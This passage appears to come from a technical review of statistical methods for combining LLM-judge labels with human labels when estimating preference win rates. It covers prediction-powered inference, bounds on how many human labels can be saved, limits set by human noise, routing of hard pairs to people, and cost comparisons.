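The developer can estimate the judge's bias by having people label a random sample of the pairs, then subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a win rate, the estimate is

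$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right),$$

where $\tilde s$ is 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 if it prefers B, and $s$ records the human choice in the same way. The first average covers N pairs that only the judge labelled. The second covers n other pairs that both the judge and a person labelled.

Suppose the judge prefers A on 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the judge prefers A 59% of the time and people do 53% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 6 points, and subtracting it from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 54%. Equivalently, the judge's preference rate for A was 1 point lower on the 200 pairs than on the 10,000, so the method raises the human figure from 53% to 54%.

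As long as the 200 pairs are a random sample, even a terrible judge doesn't introduce systematic error into the estimate, though it does make it less precise. If the judge and the people agree on 80% of the 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. A refined version adds only part of the 1-point adjustment, here about 60%, because the judge's labels are an imperfect guide to how people would have chosen. That gives an estimate of 53.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points, about what 310 human labels alone would give.

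Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, contrasts this with common practice, in which researchers collect some human ratings, check that the judge agrees with them well enough, then discard them and rely on the judge. The human ratings cost the same either way. Kim also notes that researchers often check agreement on convenient items, and a convenience sample would undermine the correction.

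### How much the correction saves

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between human and simulated labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for choices between two options, no unbiased method that uses a random human sample can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If people and the judge each prefer A half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 80% gives a ρ of 0.6 and a factor of about 1.56, so 640 human labels could replace 1,000. Agreement of 65% gives a ρ of 0.3 and a factor of about 1.10. Halving the number of human labels needed requires agreement of about 85%, which is higher than most judges achieved in earlier comparisons.

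These factors assume unlimited free simulated labels. Kim's formula gives the number of human labels needed when the simulated ones are limited:

$$n = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1/n^* - \rho^2/N},$$

where n* is the number that would be enough without a judge and N is now the total number of pairs that the judge labels. With 80% agreement and an n* of 1,000, having the judge label 2,000 pairs reduces the human labels to 780. Going up to 10,000 pairs reduces them only to 664. At AlpacaFarm's prices, the total bill is $258 with 2,000 pairs and $319 with 10,000, while 1,000 human labels with no judge cost $300.

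Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best balance. The share of pairs that people should label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{price of a judge's label}}{\text{price of a human label}}\times\frac{M}{V-M}},$$

where V is the variance of the human labels and M is the average squared difference between a human label and the judge's prediction of it. For a judge with 80% agreement, the best prediction is a 0.8 or 0.2 chance that a person prefers A, not a flat yes or no. M is then 0.16 and V is 0.25, so at a price ratio of 1 to 25, people should label 27% of the pairs.

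| Agreement with people | Largest factor, free judge labels | Share of pairs people should label | Cost of matching $300 of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.10 | 64% | $308 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 27% | $254 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 15% | $173 |
| 95% | 5.26 | 10% | $114 |

At 65% agreement, even the best mixture costs more than using people alone. A cheaper judge would change that, but it couldn't bring the cost below $273, because the developer would still need 910 human labels.

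### The limit set by human noise

Better judges can't raise the saving indefinitely, because people are inconsistent. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, separated the two causes. Write v for the variance between different people's labels on the same item, divided by the variance between the items' average labels. The largest possible factor is

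$$\frac{1+v}{1-\rho^2+v},$$

where ρ now measures how closely the judge tracks the average human judgement of each item, not a single label. For a perfect judge, ρ is 1 and the factor is (1 + v)/v.

If every pair has a usual choice that people depart from 20% of the time, as the 68% self-agreement in the ChatGPT-history experiment would imply, then v is 0.16/0.09, or about 1.78. Even a perfect judge, which always picks the usual choice, would then save a factor of only 1.56. That judge agrees with 80% of the labels, so its saving matches the figure for 80% agreement.

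Chaganty and colleagues measured v on summaries and answers to questions and found values from 0.36 to 1.23. A perfect judge could therefore have reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of 3.8 at the lowest v and 1.8 at the highest. The automatic metrics of the time, such as counting the words shared by a summary and a reference text, saved only 7–13%. Changing the human task also helped. When people corrected a faulty sentence instead of rating it on a scale, and the researchers counted the edits, the variance between annotators fell to a third.

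On a fixed budget, asking two people about every pair makes the estimated win rate less precise, so it doesn't get around the limit. It halves the noise on each pair but also halves the number of pairs. Second labels are still useful for measuring noise.

### Judging models that are better than the judge

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that the saving can't exceed a factor of two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is right about 90 of those 100 answers. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes and the saving is at most a factor of 1.8. A judge that rejected ten answers at random would save nothing, even though it would be unbiased and would agree with the truth about 82% of the time.

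In tests with expert preferences on MT-Bench, the factor always stayed below two. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The models are old, but the proof depends only on whether the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges, not on how capable the judge is. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises to four.

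The factor-of-two proof covers fewer preference comparisons than its reputation suggests. A model's "accuracy" in a head-to-head comparison is its win rate, so the proof applies only if the model wins at least as often as the judge agrees with people. It doesn't apply, for example, if the model wins 55% of the time and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. The correlation between the judge's labels and people's still limits the factor to about 1.56 in that case, so the conclusion is much the same, but the limit comes from the judge's disagreement with people rather than the model's strength.

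### Choosing which pairs people judge

These limits all assume that people label a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a rule for sending people more of the pairs the judge is likely to get wrong. The chance that a pair goes to a person rises with the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and every pair above a certain expected error goes to a person. Hard pairs would then count too much in the estimate, so the method divides each human correction by the pair's chance of selection. A correction on a pair with a one-in-four chance counts four times.

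Every pair needs some chance of going to a human rater. If people label only the pairs on which the judge has low confidence, the developer can't correct its high-confidence mistakes, such as strongly favoring answers with citations.

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of the pairs in the easy half of a dataset and 65% of the pairs in the hard half. If people label the same share of both halves, the best share is 22%, and matching $300 of human labels costs $230. If people label 13% of the easy half and 28% of the hard half, the cost drops to $206.

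Kim found gains of a similar size. Routing reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9% when the judge was much better on one group of items than on the other, and by barely 2% when the difference was moderate. One of Kim's examples makes the gain look larger because it compares an allocation that needs 94 human ratings with one that needs 195, and the second allocation sends most of the ratings to the items on which the judge is already reliable. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101 ratings by the same formula.

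Routing also requires knowing where the judge fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this information is missing at the start and that a judge's own confidence is an imperfect substitute. But a judge's agreement with people can vary so much that a small pilot with human raters would reveal the differences. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation.

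When developers rank many models, they may use the results so far to choose which pair to compare next. The usual formulas assume that earlier preferences don't affect this choice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to this case, and its estimates remain valid even if the assumed preference model, such as Bradley-Terry, is wrong.

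### What each use requires

The table prices a human check and planned repeats for four uses of simulated labels, at 30 cents per judgement.

| Use | Human check | Cost | Cost of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging an algorithm | One training run on human labels for 1,000 pairs | $300 | $30 for 100 |
| Ranking two systems to within 3 points | About 785 human labels to correct a judge with 80% agreement | $271, including the judge | $150 for 500 |
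| Training for a population | 300 comparisons of the finished system with the starting one | $90 | $150 for 500 |
| Predicting one person | 100 of that person's own choices | $30 per person | $6 for 20 |

A programmed rater is enough to test whether an algorithm's code works, and its labels are almost free. A researcher who claims that the algorithm will learn from people needs to test it with human raters. One human label per pair is cheap, but collecting 50 per pair, as Metcalf and colleagues did for their robots, would raise the total cost from $300 to $15,000.

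For ranking, the developer needs a new human sample for every new system, because the judge's bias may differ from one system to the next. Repeat labels show how much of the judge's disagreement with people comes from inconsistency in the human labels, and so whether a better judge is worth paying for, but they don't make the ranking more precise. Cutting the repeats from 500 to 100 would widen the margin of error on the group's self-agreement from about 4 points to about 9.

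Errors in simulated labels are harder to correct when training a preference model than when estimating an average, because the model learns from individual labels. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores is a form of logistic regression, so prediction-powered inference can in principle correct the training loss by adding the average difference between the loss on human labels and the loss on simulated ones. But its guarantees cover regression with a fixed set of features, not large neural networks, and a small human sample may contain no example of a rare mistake that the policy later exploits.

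Human effort may be better spent improving the simulated labels before training. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues compared several labelling methods against human-verified reference labels.

| Who labelled | Agreement, objective tasks | Agreement, subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
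| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The reference labels probably favour the assisted methods, because the people who verified them could also use AI tools. If the gain from assistance is real, it matters more than routing. On balanced labels, raising agreement from 63% to 84% increases the largest saving factor from 1.07 to 1.86.

Whichever kind of label is used, people from the intended population still have to compare the finished system with the starting one. About 300 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%, which is roughly what the assistant trained against the fitted user achieved. The $90 in the table covers comparisons of single answers. If each comparison took as long as a PRISM-X trial, 300 would cost about £780.

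Correcting a group's average does not improve predictions about one person. Each person has to supply their own labels, and asking some questions twice is essential for interpreting them. Matching 75% of someone's choices is a poor result for a simulated rater if that person always repeats their choices, but it is close to the ceiling of about 80% if the person repeats only 68% of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting repeats in separate sessions. Adding 20 repeats for each participant in PRISM-X would have cost about £1.60 per person, or 16% more, if people judged saved conversations at the average price of 8p per judgment. Bringing them back for a second session would add to that cost, and not everybody returns.
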